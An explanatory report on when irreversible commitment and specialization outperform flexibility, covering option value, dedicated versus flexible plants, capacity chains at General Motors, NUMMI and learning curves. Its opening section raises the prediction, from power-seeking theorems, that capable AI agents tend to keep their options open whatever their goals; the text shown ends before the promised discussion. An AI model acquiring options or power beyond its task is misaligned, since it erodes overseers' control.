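# When commitment and specialization outperform flexibility under change

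## What flexibility is worth and what it costs

Flexibility is the ability to change course easily later. Its opposite is commitment, a choice that is hard or impossible to reverse. A refundable train ticket gives a traveller flexibility, while a cheaper non-refundable one commits them to the trip. The refundable ticket is often the better purchase in a changing world, but someone who nearly always travels as planned will lose money by buying it every time. Economists, engineers, organization scholars and biologists have all studied versions of this trade-off, asking when the less reversible choice does better.

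The answer also matters for a prediction about artificial intelligence. Some theorists, drawing on mathematical results known as the power-seeking theorems, expect that capable AI agents will tend to keep their options open whatever their final goals. After covering the evidence from firms, factories and learners, this report ends by considering whether that prediction holds when staying flexible means giving something up.

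Specialization and hedging are easily confused with these terms. Specialization means shaping resources or skills so that they serve one use better and other uses worse. A pizza oven, for example, bakes pizza better than a kitchen oven but roasts chicken worse. Hedging means spreading resources over several paths so that no single change ruins the result, as when a farmer plants both wheat and potatoes. Specialization often brings commitment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant, which can make only steel, so its resale value falls just when its owner wants to sell it. But specialization can also involve very little commitment, as when someone rents a specialized tool by the day.

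Hedging and flexibility differ in a similar way. Shachter and Mandelbaum (2013), in *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*, distinguish a robust investment, which does tolerably well in many market conditions, from an adaptive one, which the owner can shift easily when conditions change. Flexibility here means adaptiveness, while robustness is closer to hedging. They also define a decision as "an irrevocable allocation of resources", so a person who can still change her mind without losing anything has not yet decided. On that definition, every decision commits some resources, and the practical question is how much to commit.

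### The argument from free options

The basic case for flexibility is that adding an action to a menu never hurts an agent who will choose from it later. *Preference for Commitment* (Dean, 2022) gives the argument. If the new action is better than everything already on the menu, the agent will take it and gain, and if not, the agent can ignore it and lose nothing. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) uses the term "preference for flexibility" for this pattern of choice, in which a set of options is at least as good as every one of its subsets.

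Uncertainty turns "never worse" into "often better". Dean's example is a choice made now between menus of drinks for a day in March. If the agent will learn the state of the world *s* (say, the weather) before picking a drink, the value today of a menu *A* is

U(A) = Σ μ(s) · max u(x, s),

where μ(s) is the probability of state *s*, u(x, s) is the value of drink *x* in that state, and the agent takes the maximum over the drinks on the menu. Some invented numbers show the effect. Let cocoa be worth 10 on a cold day and 2 on a warm one, lemonade the reverse, and each kind of day equally likely. A menu with only cocoa is worth 6, and so is a menu with only lemonade. A menu with both is worth 10, because the agent gets the right drink either way.

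The extra 4 comes entirely from learning the weather before ordering. If the agent had to order first, the double menu would also be worth 6. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, relate the value of flexibility to how much information the agent expects to receive. An agent that will learn nothing useful has no reason to give anything up for flexibility.

### Choosing before and after the news

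Option value is the expected gain from being able to choose later, with more information. Pindyck calculates it in dollars with a two-period example. A firm can build a widget factory for $800, which it can never recover. The factory costs nothing to run and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10 percent.

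If the firm builds today, it pays $800 for a factory whose expected sales are worth $1,100 in today's money. The project's net present value (expected receipts minus costs, with later sums discounted for interest) is therefore $300, and under the usual business-school rule the firm should build. Suppose it instead waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up. Half the time it will pay $800 for a factory worth $1,650, a gain of $850, and the other half it will do nothing. Half of $850, discounted by one year, is $386, so waiting is worth $86 more than building today.

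That $86 is the option value minus the gain from commitment, and both can be calculated from Pindyck's figures. If the firm waited a year and then built whatever the price, the plan would be worth about $273. That is $27 less than building now, because the firm would miss the first $100 sale but save $73 by paying for the factory a year later. The $27 is the gain from commitment, meaning what the committed path earns or saves compared with the flexible one. But a firm that waits can also use what it learns. If the price falls, it can skip a factory that would have cost $800 and been worth $550. An even chance of avoiding that $250 loss a year from now is worth about $114 today. This is the option value, and subtracting the $27 gives the $86, allowing for rounding.

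Commitment is worthwhile when the gain from it exceeds the option value given up. Here the gain is $27 and the option value is $114, so the firm should wait. Pindyck shows that the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642. The right-hand column below shows the same calculation for a $600 factory, a figure chosen here for illustration.

| | Factory costs $800 | Factory costs $600 |
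|---|---|---|
| Value of building now | $300 | $500 |
| Value of waiting for the news | $386 | $477 |
| Gain from commitment | $27 | $45 |
| Option value given up | $114 | $23 |
| Better choice | Wait | Build now |

The widget market is the same across the columns, including the uncertainty about price, and building the factory is just as irreversible. But a cheaper factory is a smaller mistake if the price falls, so learning the price before building is worth less and no longer makes up for the year of lost sales.

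The literature uses "option value" for more than one quantity. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, compares the measure from environmental economics, which captures the value of learning once the decision-maker has decided to wait, with the one from the investment literature. The $114 is a quantity of the first kind, while Pindyck calls the net $86 the "flexibility option". Subtracting the cost of delay from the $86, which already includes it, would count that cost twice and make commitment look better than it is.

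The same example also shows how flexibility differs from hedging. Pindyck lets the firm sell widgets in advance on a futures market, which cancels its exposure to the price. Building now is then worth $300 for certain instead of $300 on average, but waiting is still worth $386. Waiting is worth more because it lets the firm avoid building a factory that would lose money, which the hedge does not.

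### When the option has a price

The free-option argument is valid, but it assumes that the option is free. Chávez and Shachter (2013) observe in *Decision Flexibility* that the option to revise is "typically never free", since information and switching both cost something. In their example, a party held outdoors is worth $100 in sun and nothing in rain; on the porch, it is worth $90 and $20; indoors, $40 and $50. They score each venue for brittleness, which is how far it falls short of the best available venue on average, across every possible probability of sun from 0 to 1. The porch is the least brittle at $7.29, against $12.29 for outdoors (the paper prints $12.74, an arithmetical slip) and about $17.30 for indoors. Yet with an 80 percent chance of sun, the porch is the wrong choice even though it looks the most adaptable, because its expected value is $76 and that of outdoors is $80.

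That porch is flexible only in the robust sense, because nobody moves the party once it has begun. Chávez and Shachter add a second version in which a host who provisionally picks the porch can pay $1 on the day for a forecast that is right 90 percent of the time, and then move the tables for $5. With a 70 percent chance of sun, they find that this flexible plan is worth about $73, compared with $70 for firmly committing to outdoors.

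If the chance of sun goes back to 80 percent, a variation that is not in the paper, the result reverses. With the forecast and the move both free, the porch plan would be worth $84.20 against $80 for outdoors, consistent with the free-option argument. The $6 charge lowers the porch plan's value to $78.20. Slightly more predictable weather has reduced the option's value to $4.20, which is less than its $6 cost, so the host should commit to the garden.

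The $6 combines two kinds of cost. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, a 2010 paper on how organisms cope with new conditions, distinguishes the cost of maintaining the capacity to change from the cost of each change. The price of a refundable ticket includes the first kind, and a rebooking fee is the second. An agent bears the first even if conditions never change, whereas the second grows with how often it uses its flexibility. The paper also discusses the idea that tolerating a wider range of conditions lowers an organism's performance in its best environment. Biologists have modelled that trade-off, but the evidence for it is still in dispute.

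Calling flexibility "free" also assumes that the agent will want later what it wants now. Dean works through a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which a dieter values a salad at 4 and a burger at 1. A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 4 to this dieter, but one that also serves burgers is worth 1, because the dieter will give in and order the burger. Even when the dieter can resist, as with a mildly tempting plate of fish, the effort of resisting lowers the menu's value to 3. An agent with stable goals and no weakness of will doesn't have this problem, though it still has to pay for forecasts and for moving tables.

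There is a serious reply on behalf of flexibility. The test for commitment uses only the possibilities that the agent has thought of, and the nastiest surprises are usually not on the list. Shachter and Mandelbaum try to allow for this by deliberately magnifying the uncertainty in the model. For a risk-averse agent and a normally distributed payoff, the sure sum that the agent would accept in place of a plan is

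mean − (k · r / 2) · variance,

where *r* measures aversion to risk and *k* is the magnification, equal to 1 when the agent takes its model at face value. Suppose, with invented figures, that a specialized plan has a mean of 100 and a variance of 400, a steadier plan has a mean of 90 and a variance of 100, and *r* is 0.05. At *k* = 1 the specialized plan wins, 90 to 87.5. At *k* = 2 it loses, 80 to 85.

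This is a good reason to want a margin of safety before committing, but it doesn't establish how large the margin should be, and Shachter and Mandelbaum concede that their assumptions are hard to justify. A large enough *k* always favors the steadier plan, whatever its disadvantages, so the method can justify any amount of caution. The margin should depend on how much the agent ought to distrust its own model, and past surprises in the same line of business are probably a better guide to that than the formula.

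### Four costs of staying flexible

Most of the costs of flexibility found in research on firms and learners are larger and less visible than a rebooking fee. A plant dedicated to one product can often make it more cheaply than a plant built to handle many. Practice also makes an agent more efficient at a task, and an agent that keeps switching tasks gets less practice at each.

Search can also be wasted, because an agent that keeps looking for alternatives spends time and money learning things that may be out of date before it can use them. Posen and Levinthal, in *Chasing a Moving Target*, study how change in the environment can make deliberate efforts to adapt less valuable as well as more. Search also takes attention, because an agent without a settled routine has to work out what to do each time. Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham (2009), in *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy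 of Simple Rules*, point out that improvising takes more attention than following a rule and produces more mistakes. They cite a technology firm with few rules or fixed roles, where staff enjoyed the excitement but products were late.

Flexibility can also weaken a firm's position against rivals. In the business-strategy book *Commitment*, Ghemawat (1991) starts from the premise that a company gains an advantage by committing itself to capabilities better than its competitors', and that such commitments tend to be expensive and hard to undo. Pindyck acknowledges that a firm may have to invest quickly to keep a competitor out, which makes the option to wait worth much less than the widget example suggests. Even an unused option can do harm, contrary to the free-option argument, because a competitor who sees that a firm is able to retreat may fight harder to make it retreat.

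### Four features of change

Whether flexibility is worth these drawbacks depends on the kind of change an agent faces. Stieglitz, Knudsen and Becker (2016), in *Adaptation and inertia in dynamic environments*, distinguish how often conditions change, how large the changes are, and in what direction they go. Direction matters because an agent that has already moved with one shift benefits if the next continues the same way and loses out if it reverses.

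The fourth feature is predictability, which is easy to confuse with frequency. Demand for ice cream changes greatly every year, but sellers expect it to fall each autumn. In their simulations, Davis and colleagues treat velocity, the rate at which new opportunities arrive, separately from unpredictability, the lack of pattern among them. They describe each opportunity as a string of ones and zeros and measure its disorder on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is 1 when ones and zeros are equally likely and 0.88 when the split is 70/30, so even a fairly marked pattern leaves most of the disorder.

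In *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015) simulated the evolution of animals whose insulation had to suit a fluctuating temperature. Having the ability to adjust insulation carried a one-time loss of fitness, and each adjustment after development reduced fitness further. The researchers varied how fast the temperature cycled relative to a lifetime and how well a cue such as day length predicted it. When change was fast and the cue reliable, the animals evolved to keep adjusting throughout life. When change was just as fast but the cue did not predict temperature, they evolved to ignore it and keep a fixed, intermediate level of insulation that was rarely ideal but never disastrous. When the cycle was slower and the cue still good, they adjusted only once, during development, because the benefit of further adjustments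 no longer outweighed the loss of fitness. Firms do not evolve by mutation, so the boundaries between these outcomes will not apply to them, but the reason flexibility was useless without a reliable cue does. Jones and Ostroy give the same reason for investors: the ability to react is worth only as much as the information available to react to.

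## Dedicated and flexible production

A dedicated factory has equipment suited to one product or one rate of output, while a flexible factory can switch among several at little extra cost. Dedicated factories are often cheaper to run, partly because of economies of scale, meaning that unit cost falls as current output rises. In a hypothetical example, general-purpose tools can make a car door for $60. A set of dies, steel forms shaped for that one door, costs $2 million but can press each door for $10. The dies save $50 a door, so they pay for themselves after 40,000 doors. A factory making 400,000 doors of one design spends $15 on each, including the dies. If it spreads the same output over twenty designs, it makes only 20,000 of each, so general-purpose tools are cheaper.

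High volume lowers the cost per door by spreading the price of the dies over more doors and by making the dies worth buying. But the dies can't press any other door, so the factory has committed $2 million to one design.

Making several products on the same equipment also requires changeovers. Suppose stopping the press to swap one set of dies for another costs $3,000 in lost output. The swap adds $10 to the cost of each door in a batch of 300, but only $1 in a batch of 3,000. Larger batches lower the cost per door, but they fill the warehouse with one design while customers may be asking for another. A press that makes the same door all year avoids this tradeoff because it needs no changeovers.

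Economies of scale have limits. Once the press is running around the clock, making more doors requires a second press, which may be no cheaper per door than the first. Economies of scale depend on how much the factory makes now, unlike the savings from accumulated experience, which helped make Ford's Model T cheaper.

### Steep and flat cost curves

Equipment can suit a particular rate of output as well as a particular product. In a 1939 article on production in the short run, the economist George Stigler compared plants by the shape of their cost curves. Weiss (2001), in *Flexibility and Competition in U.S. Food Manufacturing Industries*, follows Stigler in measuring flexibility by the slope of the marginal cost curve, which shows the cost of one more unit at each level of output. The flatter the curve, the more flexible the plant, because it can speed up or slow down with less effect on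 the cost of the next unit.

In a passage that Weiss quotes, Stigler observes that a plant certain to produce a given weekly quantity will have lower costs at that quantity than a plant with a flatter cost curve, built to be "passably efficient" anywhere from half that quantity to double it.

Two imaginary plants are both designed around 100 units a week. The steep plant makes 100 units for $700, and the flat one makes them for $800. At either plant, each unit above 100 adds $7 to the cost and each unit below 100 subtracts $7. Any departure from 100 also adds a penalty, which is the square of the distance from 100 times 5 cents at the steep plant and 1 cent at the flat one.

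| Units made in a week | Steep plant, cost per unit | Flat plant, cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $9.50 | $9.50 |
| 100 | $7.00 | $8.00 |
| 150 | $7.83 | $7.83 |
| 200 | $9.50 | $8.00 |

The steep plant is cheaper anywhere between 50 and 150 units. Over many weeks, it has the lower average cost as long as the squared distance of output from 100 averages less than 2,500. If output averages 100, this means a standard deviation below 50. Even if orders alternate weekly between 60 and 140 units, the steep plant still costs less, averaging $780 a week against $816. The flat plant is justified only if demand varies enough, and often enough, to cancel out the $100 that the steep plant saves in a week of 100 units.

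Weiss builds the same trade-off into a model of a firm choosing its technology. The flexible technology has a fixed cost *f* and a flatter marginal cost curve, and the inflexible one has no fixed cost and a steeper curve. If a monopolist faces the price *a* − *Q* when it sells *Q* units, and production costs *c* times *Q* squared, its best attainable profit is

a² / (4(1 + c)) − f.

Using Weiss's formula with invented figures, if *a* = 20, the inflexible technology at *c* = 1 earns 50, and the flexible one at *c* = 0.5 earns about 66.7 before its fixed cost, *f*. The firm should therefore choose the flexible technology if *f* is below 16.7. Doubling *a* to 40 raises this limit to 66.7, because a larger market gives the firm more output over which to spread the fixed cost. Flexibility can therefore have economies of scale too, so large producers do not always do best with dedicated plants.

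Demand in this model is known in advance, so the flexible technology's only advantage is that it makes large outputs cheaper. The model leaves out its ability to cope with surprises, which was the reason for wanting it in Stigler's comparison. Weiss also shows that a monopolist may refuse a flexible technology that would benefit the firm and its customers taken together. In the example with *a* = 20, this happens when *f* lies between 16.7 and about 26.4. Customers would gain from the larger output and lower price, but the firm doesn't count their gain when it decides.

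Weiss then estimated the slopes for 299 American manufacturing industries from 1962 to 1989. In the simplest version, a 10 percent rise in output went with a rise of about 0.3 percent in marginal cost, so the curve was nearly flat. Food manufacturers had flatter curves than other industries once Weiss allowed for differences such as market concentration and growth. Weiss's explanation is that food is costly to store. A maker of hammers can produce at a steady rate and let stock absorb changes in sales, while a dairy has to adjust its output.

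These estimates are a weak guide to the choice a single plant faces. An industry can expand by opening new plants, and that expansion is little evidence of how costs behave inside an existing one. Weiss also assumed the extra fixed cost of flexibility rather than measuring it, so the figures can't show whether the flatter curves were worth having.

### Break-even points and retooling

Changes in the kind of product, as opposed to the quantity, lead to a similar calculation. Imagine a factory whose customers want version A of a product in some periods and version B in others. A flexible plant makes either version for 10 a unit. A plant dedicated to A makes A for 7, but B costs it 15, because workers have to finish each unit by hand. (These figures are also invented.) If the chance of customers wanting B is *q* in every period, the dedicated plant's average cost is

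7 + 8q,

and it beats the flexible plant's 10 as long as *q* is below 3/8.

The dedicated plant saves 3 in a good period and loses 5 in a bad one, so it costs less on average as long as fewer than 3/8 of periods are bad. This threshold depends heavily on how much extra the flexible plant costs. If the flexible plant could run at 8 a unit, the threshold would fall to 1/8.

So far, the dedicated plant has had to live with its original equipment. Often a firm can retool instead. Let demand switch from one version to the other with probability *p* each period and then stay there until it switches again. A plant that never retools will end up facing the wrong version about half the time, at an average cost of 11, and will lose to the flexible plant in the long run. If the plant can retool immediately for a cost *R*, expressed per unit of one period's output, its average cost is

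7 + pR.

Dedicating and retooling is now better as long as *pR* is less than 3. If *R* is 20, the firm should dedicate when *p* is below 0.15, which is about one change every seven periods. If *R* is 6, it should dedicate unless demand switches at least every other period on average. If *R* is below 3, it should dedicate however often demand changes. A plant that can retool this cheaply is specialized but hardly committed, like the person who rents a specialized tool by the day.

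In practice, retooling takes time. Suppose the plant spends one period making the new version by hand at 15 a unit before the new equipment is ready. Each change then costs *R* plus 8, and the condition becomes *p*(*R* + 8) < 3. With *R* at 20, the limit on *p* drops from 0.15 to about 0.11. If *R* is zero, the limit is 3/8 again, because the only added cost of a change comes from the period the plant spends with the wrong equipment.

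Hagspiel, an economist at Tilburg University, reaches similar advice with a more elaborate model, in which a monopolist sells two products and faces uncertain demand. Flexible capacity costs more to acquire but can switch between the products at no cost, while dedicated capacity is cheaper but makes only one of them. Hagspiel finds that flexibility is most worthwhile when uncertainty is high, both products are quite profitable and customers do not readily substitute one for the other. The last condition makes sense because a firm has less need to switch its production if customers will switch their purchases. When the firm has rivals, the size of the market matters as well as its volatility. *Capacity Commitment versus Flexibility* (Boyer and Moreaux, 1997) shows that low volatility favors inflexible technology in a market of intermediate size, but that a large market favors flexible technology.

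### Two plants that share their capacity

These examples compare a fully dedicated plant with a fully flexible one. Most manufacturers have several plants and can make each of them flexible to a different degree. Jordan and Graves (1991), in *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility*, studied this choice for car assembly at General Motors, where Jordan worked. One to three years before production starts, a car maker has to decide which models each plant will be able to build. Forecasts made that early had missed actual sales by about 40 percent on average, some too high and some too low.

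Their simplest example has two plants that can each build 100 cars a year, and two models, A and B. Annual demand for each model is independently 50, 100 or 150 cars, with equal probability. The firm sees the demand before it sets production, and it loses any customer it cannot supply. Expected total sales are 167 cars a year if each plant builds one model, and 178 if both plants can build both.

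The gain of 11 comes from only two of the nine demand combinations, where one model has demand of 50 and the other 150. With dedicated plants, half of one plant would then stand idle while 50 customers for the other model went away. In the other seven combinations, the flexible plants sell exactly as many cars as the dedicated ones. When demand is 100 for A and 150 for B, for example, both plants are already full, and flexibility can't add capacity.

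That is also why flexibility is worthless when capacity is very low or very high. If each plant can build only 50 cars, the minimum demand, both are always full and have no spare capacity to share. If each can build 150, the maximum demand, both can always meet their own demand. Flexibility helps only when one plant has spare capacity and another has too little. Between these extremes, Jordan and Graves find that the benefit changes little, even when total capacity is 25 percent above or below expected demand.

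A firm can also cope with uncertain demand by building bigger dedicated plants. Jordan and Graves calculate that about 15 extra units of capacity at each plant would raise expected sales by roughly as much as flexibility does. But more equipment would sit idle. The enlarged plants would use about 77 percent of their capacity on average, compared with 83 percent for the original dedicated plants and 89 percent for the flexible ones. The better choice depends on whether building spare capacity costs more than making existing capacity flexible.

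Jordan and Graves leave the costs of flexibility out of these calculations, but their sales figures imply a limit on what a firm should pay for it. Suppose each car earns a margin of $1,600 before any cost of flexibility. If flexibility adds $100 to the cost of every car, a sixteenth of the margin, two flexible plants earn the same as two dedicated ones. If it adds more, the firm should keep its plants dedicated and accept that it will sometimes turn customers away. This limit is low, given how uncertain demand is in the example.

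### Ten plants in a chain

With more plants, the benefit grows and a cheaper way to get it becomes available. Jordan and Graves simulated ten plants and ten models. Each plant could build 100 cars, and demand for each model ranged from 20 to 180, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40. Expected sales were 853 cars with one model per plant and 954 with every model in every plant. The second arrangement would be extremely expensive because it requires ninety additional links, where a link means that one plant is equipped to build one model.

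The researchers then added links one at a time. They gave model A to plant 2 as well as plant 1, model B to plant 3 as well as plant 2, and so on, until the tenth link gave model J to plant 1 and closed the circle. Each plant could now build two models. Expected sales rose to 950, and this gain was more than 95 percent of what all ninety links would bring.

A chain is a group of plants and models that such links connect, directly or indirectly. Suppose that model A sells 30 more cars than expected and model G sells 30 fewer. No plant builds both, but plant 7, which builds G and F, can use its spare capacity to build 30 more of model F. Plant 6 can then build 30 fewer of F and 30 more of E. Plants 5, 4 and 3 make similar adjustments, which gives plant 2 room to build 30 more of model A. Six plants have each changed their mix slightly, and the spare capacity has in effect moved from plant 7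 to plant 2.

The arrangement of the links matters as much as their number. Jordan and Graves also tried adding ten links that joined the plants in five separate pairs, so each pair could share capacity only between its own two models.

| Arrangement | Links | Expected sales | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per plant | 10 | 853 | 0% |
| Five separate pairs | 20 | 896 | 43% |
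| One chain, circle left open | 19 | 929 | 75% |
| One chain, circle closed | 20 | 950 | 96% |
| Every model in every plant | 100 | 954 | 100% |

The link that closes the circle adds 21 cars, and the next eighty links add 4 in total. At the same margin of $1,600, the first ten links bring in an average of about $15,500 a year each, and the remaining eighty about $80 each. A firm that compared only full dedication with full flexibility might decide to stay fully dedicated because of the cost of a hundred links. It would miss the chain, in which every plant is still quite specialized. Stopping before the circle is closed can also be a mistake, since the first nine links bring in much less on average than the tenth.

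Jordan and Graves give a formula that explains why long chains work. When total capacity equals total expected demand, the expected number of lost sales is approximately

0.4 · σ · √(m²ρ + K · m · (1 − ρ)),

where *m* is the number of models, σ is the standard deviation of demand for each, *K* is the number of separate chains, and ρ is the correlation between the demands for any two models. The formula treats each chain as if it were totally flexible inside. With ten models, a standard deviation of 40 and no correlation, ten separate plants lose about 160 sales, and a single chain loses about 51. (The simulated losses are slightly smaller because the simulation rules out extreme demand.) A long chain does better because high demand for some models tends to offset low demand for others, and it has more models over which this can happen.

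Correlation in demand between models weakens the benefit. If ρ is 0.3, the single chain loses about 97 sales, while the ten separate plants still lose 160. If ρ is 1, demand for all the models rises and falls together and the chain also loses 160, so its flexibility doesn't help. In a recession that hits every model equally, every plant has spare capacity, but no model needs it. Shifting tastes among models are therefore a good reason to build a chain, but uncertainty about total car sales is not.

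Jordan and Graves found the same result when they applied their method to sixteen vehicles and eight plants, using disguised but realistic figures and assuming that demand for similar cars was somewhat correlated. Total flexibility would have raised expected sales from 1.76 million to 1.92 million and required 110 new links. Six well-placed links achieved 94 percent of that gain. Several sets of six did about equally well, so a firm could choose whichever was cheapest to install.

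Jordan and Graves argue that chains should be cheap for another reason: each plant needs to build only products that are similar to each other. One plant might build a truck and a van, and another the van and a car, so no plant would have to build both trucks and cars. This is plausible, but they have no cost data to support it. Their model also assumes that plants can change their product mix instantly and at no cost, so it leaves out the changeovers that made small batches of doors expensive.

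### The case for rigid organization

A chain helps when customers want more of one existing model and less of another. It helps less when the firm has to introduce a new model, which requires new tools, parts and instructions for nearly every job. The main obstacle to introducing one may be the firm's own organization.

The traditional argument in organization theory is that an organization must give up some efficiency to become more flexible. On this view, efficient production requires bureaucracy, meaning standard procedures, narrow jobs and a clear hierarchy. Workers who do the same task the same way every time make fewer mistakes and need less supervision. But the same rules discourage people from trying anything new, and a worker who knows one job thoroughly may struggle when the job changes.

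Ghemawat and Ricart Costa (1993), in *The organizational tension between static and dynamic efficiency*, distinguish static efficiency, which means refining the products, processes and capabilities a firm already has, from dynamic efficiency, which means developing new ones. They conclude that firms tend toward one extreme or the other.

An extreme can be best when the parts of an organization reinforce each other. In a simple illustration (not the paper's model), a firm devotes a share *s* of its effort to refinement and the rest to new products, and its payoff is *s*² + (1 − *s*)². Either extreme earns 1, and an even split earns 0.5. The squares reflect the assumption that strict procedures are worth more when pay, training and promotion all support them, and that a few strict procedures in an otherwise loose organization achieve little. If each kind of effort had diminishing returns instead,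 an even split would be best. Whether a firm should choose an extreme is therefore an empirical question about how strongly its practices support each other.

Ghemawat and Ricart Costa also find that irreversibility tends to favor dynamic efficiency. A firm that can't reorganize later has to consider how each kind of organization would fare after conditions change, and one that only refines existing products is likely to fare worse. Irreversibility makes the choice a commitment, but a firm can commit itself to developing new products as well as to refining existing ones.

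O'Reilly and Tushman (2008) suggest that efficiency and innovation "need not be strategic tradeoffs" if a firm's senior managers can run both kinds of activity at once, an ability known as ambidexterity. Their review ends with a set of propositions, so it shows how firms might avoid the trade-off but doesn't test whether they do.

### Two model changes at NUMMI

A more direct answer comes from New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a car plant in Fremont, California, that was a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota and used Toyota's production methods. In *Flexibility Versus Efficiency?*, Adler, Goldoftas and Levine (1999) examined how the plant handled two major model changes, to new passenger cars in the 1993 model year and a new pickup truck in 1995. They judged it to be far above the industry average in both efficiency and flexibility. It was also highly bureaucratic,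 with detailed standard procedures for routine work, so it had not become flexible by relaxing its rules.

Adler and colleagues identify four mechanisms that made this possible. The plant used what they call metaroutines, which are routines for changing other routines. One example is a fixed procedure for redesigning jobs. Each new job is different, but people get better at the procedure because its steps stay the same. The plant also enriched routine work by having workers and suppliers contribute ideas for improvements and changes while continuing normal production.

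The other two mechanisms separated routine work from preparation for change. In switching, workers left their usual tasks for a time to work on something new, then went back. In partitioning, separate groups did the two kinds of work in parallel. A pilot team could prepare the new model while everyone else kept building the old one, so most of the plant could stay as specialized as before until the new model was ready.

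All of this depended on conditions that many plants lack, and Adler and colleagues stress training, trust and leadership. Trust matters because a worker who thinks a time-saving idea will put a colleague out of work has a good reason to keep quiet about it. Workers who switch between building cars and planning changes also need training to be competent at both.

In terms of the earlier example, NUMMI had reduced *R*, the cost of retooling, but had to pay for this all the time. Suppose that extra training adds 1 to the cost of every unit but cuts *R* from 20 to 6. The dedicated plant's average cost changes from 7 + 20*p* to 8 + 6*p*. The training saves more than it costs if *p* is above 1/14, meaning that change comes more often than one period in fourteen. The trained plant also costs less than the flexible one, at 10 a unit, as long as *p* is below 1/3.

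The first of the two model changes was also hard on workers. *Ergonomics, Employee Involvement, and the Toyota Production System*, a 1997 companion article by the same researchers, describes how California's workplace-safety regulator cited NUMMI for paying too little attention to ergonomics when it introduced the 1993 cars. The plant handled ergonomics better in the introduction two years later. An assessment of the plant's flexibility based only on cars and working hours would have missed the first change's effect on workers.

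Adler and colleagues also reviewed statistical studies of the trade-off and found the evidence for it weak. That counts against the strong claim that flexible plants are nearly always less efficient. But a real trade-off can be hard to detect when some plants have better managers than others. Suppose ordinary managers can run a dedicated plant at a cost of 7 a unit or a flexible one at 10, and excellent managers can run a dedicated plant at 5 or a flexible one at 6.5. A researcher who compared the excellent managers' flexible plant with the ordinary managers' dedicated plant would find the flexible one cheaper, even though the excellent managers would save 1.5 a unit by dedicating their plant. To measure the trade-off, the researcher would need to know what the same managers could achieve with each kind of plant, which surveys of different plants seldom show.

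The same problem limits what NUMMI can show. One plant is enough to disprove the claim that an efficient bureaucracy can't also be good at change. It also helps explain how the two can go together, because the researchers could watch the mechanisms at work. But NUMMI could have been excellent at both and still have given up some efficiency for its flexibility. A single plant, chosen because it was exceptional, also can't show how many others could do the same or what it would cost them to build the necessary training and trust.

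The kind of change matters too. A car maker plans a new model long in advance, so NUMMI had time to set up a pilot team and train people before production began. Jordan and Graves studied demand that nobody had forecast correctly, and skill at planned model changes may not help much with that.

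## Learning by doing, forgetting and the cost of changing product

The dedicated plants described so far have the same unit cost in their tenth year as in their first. In real plants, unit cost usually falls as cumulative output rises, because with practice workers make fewer mistakes and engineers find better settings for the machines. Economists call this learning by doing. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Tesla and Panasonic's battery factory in Nevada, which at first scrapped 80 to 90 percent of its output and took years to cut that to 15 percent.

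A growing firm benefits from learning and economies of scale at the same time, so the two are easy to confuse. When output stops growing, only learning can continue. A bakery that makes 100 loaves a day for ten years gains no economies of scale after the first day, but by the end it has baked 365,000 loaves and probably bakes them better. If it then buys a second oven and doubles its output, its unit cost may drop at once, before anyone has learned anything. A firm can buy scale for a new product by building a large plant, but experience takes time to build up, and much of it may be useless for anything else.

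### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor, materials and overhead that went into an airplane fell as its maker built more of them. The rule drawn from this work, called Wright's law or the experience curve, is

cost of unit *n* = cost of the first unit × n^(−α),

where α measures how quickly cost falls. Doubling *n* multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), so each doubling saves the same percentage. That percentage is the learning rate, 1 − 2^(−α). An α of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20 percent, which Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, describes as the figure that engineers came to accept after Wright. They also call this an 80 percent curve, after the share of the cost that remains.

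If the first unit on such a curve costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. Those three doublings take only seven more units, but three doublings from the thousandth unit would take another 7,000. A firm with steady output therefore reduces its unit cost quickly at first and slowly later, even though each doubling lowers that cost by the same 20 percent.

Measured rates vary widely. Barwick and colleagues collected these estimates from well-known economic studies. The last column is calculated from those rates.

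| Product | Period | Learning rate | Cost after three doublings, from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1970–1984 | about 30% | 34 |
| Liberty ships (American wartime cargo ships) | Second World War | 20% | 51 |
| Semiconductors | 1974–1992 | 20% | 51 |
| Wind turbines | 2000–2019 | 14–29% | 36–64 |
| Semiconductors | 2004–2015 | 5–8% | 78–86 |

A firm that abandons its product after three doublings gives up a two-thirds reduction in cost at the top of this range and about a seventh at the bottom.

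### How much of the curve is learning

A firm's costs can fall as it gains experience without experience being the cause. Materials may have become cheaper, or the whole industry may have adopted a better process. Causation can also run the other way, because an efficient firm sells more and so accumulates more experience.

Barwick and colleagues tried to separate these causes for electric-car batteries from 2013 to 2020. Battery costs are trade secrets, so they inferred them from car prices and a model of how car makers and battery suppliers bargain. They used government subsidies for electric cars to deal with reverse causation. A supplier whose customers sold cars in countries with generous subsidies gained experience faster, for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency. Such suppliers' costs also fell faster, as we would expect if experience lowers cost.

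The estimated learning rate was 13 percent with few other factors taken into account. It fell to about 9 percent when the researchers controlled for industry-wide progress, and to 7.5 percent when they also controlled for plant size and car makers' own experience. (A revised version by Barwick and colleagues puts the final figure at 9.2 percent.) Industry studies using aggregate data had reported 20 to 28 percent. Even at 7.5 percent, learning accounted for 35.5 percent of the fall in battery costs, because output doubled many times. Industry-wide progress accounted for another 39.9 percent.

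A firm that attributes all of the fall in cost to its own experience will overestimate the gain from commitment. Suppose a battery maker expects a 13 percent learning rate and the true rate is 7.5 percent. After its cumulative output doubles three times, its unit cost will have fallen from 100 to 79, not to the 66 it planned for. A competitor that spent those years on something else may be able to enter with access to much of the industry's progress, but it would still lack experience of its own. Barwick and colleagues estimated that a supplier learned only 4.4 percent as much from a unit made by a rival in the same country as from one of its own, although this estimate is imprecise.

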